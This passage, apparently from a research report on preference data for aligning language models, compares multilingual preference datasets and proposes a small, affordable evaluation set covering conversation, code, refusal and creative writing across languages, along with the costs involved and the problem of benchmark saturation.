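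Newer datasets add languages, countries or domains. *PRIMEAPE* includes Yoruba and people's explanations of their choices. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preference pairs. All the pairs are in English, so they vary by country but not by language. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) covers code and fiction using real decisions, such as which Stack Overflow answer won a bounty and which stories made an annual list of the best very short fiction.

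| Dataset | Languages | Tasks | Who judged | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer3-Preference* | English and 13 others, mostly with plenty of text | General requests, science, code | Over 6,400 people, with 3 to 5 per pair | Code crossed with language, unsafe requests |
| Community Alignment | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | Everyday requests, including writing | 3,603 people in five countries | Code and safety topics in the preset prompts, low-resource languages |
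| PRISM | Almost entirely English | Conversation, often about values | 1,500 people | Other languages, code, long answers |
| *PRIMEAPE* | English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian, Yoruba | Questions, dialogue, English summaries | 15 annotators, with one per pair | Code, refusals, a measure of agreement |
| *PLURAL* | English | Dilemmas about values | Nobody directly, as the labels come from survey answers | Human choices between answers, other languages, code |

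*HelpSteer3-Preference* comes closest to the design in the tasks it covers, and *PRIMEAPE* in its languages. Using both would not supply the missing combinations of language and task, because neither has Yoruba or Swahili code pairs. Their labelling rules also differ, which would make any comparison between them hard to interpret.

### A minimum for a small laboratory

Many papers test on a sample of HH-RLHF. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 of its test pairs. A laboratory with the same habit could add one language that a member of the team speaks well, and test both the starting model and the tuned one on this set:

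| Task | Material, in English and the second language | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 500 HH-RLHF prompts | Win rate against the starting model |
| Code | HumanEval's 164 problems | Share solved, before and after tuning |
| Refusal | XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts | Refusals of each kind, before and after tuning |
| Creative writing | 50 prompts, with five stories for each | Readers' choices, and similarity between stories |

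This set would detect only large failures. With 500 prompts, it could reliably detect a win rate only if it were at least about 6 points from 50%, and with 164 coding problems, it could detect a change of roughly 10 points. It would still catch a method that works in English conversation but ruins coding performance, as DPO did on the programming contest problems in Xu and colleagues' study.

Laboratories that train a reward model can use M-RewardBench, which has the same chat, safety and reasoning pairs in 23 languages and needs no new labels. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) used 1,500 of its items per language. Scoring both answers to each of those items with one judge takes 3,000 calls per language, which most laboratories can afford. The code pairs come from only 164 problems, each in six programming languages, so the analysis should treat each problem as one unit.

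Judge models can compare the conversations, but people should check a sample. *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators earned $25 an hour and spent 12 minutes on each comparison, or $5 per judgement. At that rate, two people could each judge 100 pairs in a cell for $1,000 in total. For the statistics, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free Python library that compares models on matched questions and corrects for multiple comparisons. In its reanalysis of a nine-model ranking, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

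### Cost and saturation

The full design would be expensive. At $5 per judgement, judging 50,000 pairs twice would cost $500,000, though matching would reduce this to about $250,000. Simple choices should cost less per judgement, because *PRIMEAPE*'s annotators also wrote an explanation for each of five criteria. Tests could also cut costs by replacing some of the human work on code. Community Alignment is more than four times the size of the 50,000-pair version, so a big company or a public funder could afford the full design and share the results with other laboratories.

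Even a well-funded benchmark could struggle to recruit judges. Agarwal and colleagues wanted people in Malaysia and Zimbabwe to judge their models but could not find enough on Prolific, a recruitment website. Finding Hausa or Igbo speakers who can also judge code may be harder still. A benchmark could reasonably begin with four or five languages, provided that at least one is low-resource and every task appears in each.

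Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. The best reward models exceed 95% on RewardBench, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes it as no longer useful for comparing them. The paper also reports superficial clues to the correct answers, such as correct mathematics answers that use a different format from the wrong ones. The cells of a crossed benchmark would probably saturate at different times. If models reach 97% on English conversation and 80% on Swahili code, the Swahili code cell can still separate good methods from bad ones. The organisers could keep some prompts private, replace old answers with those of newer models, and collect new human judgements mainly for the cells where models still differ.
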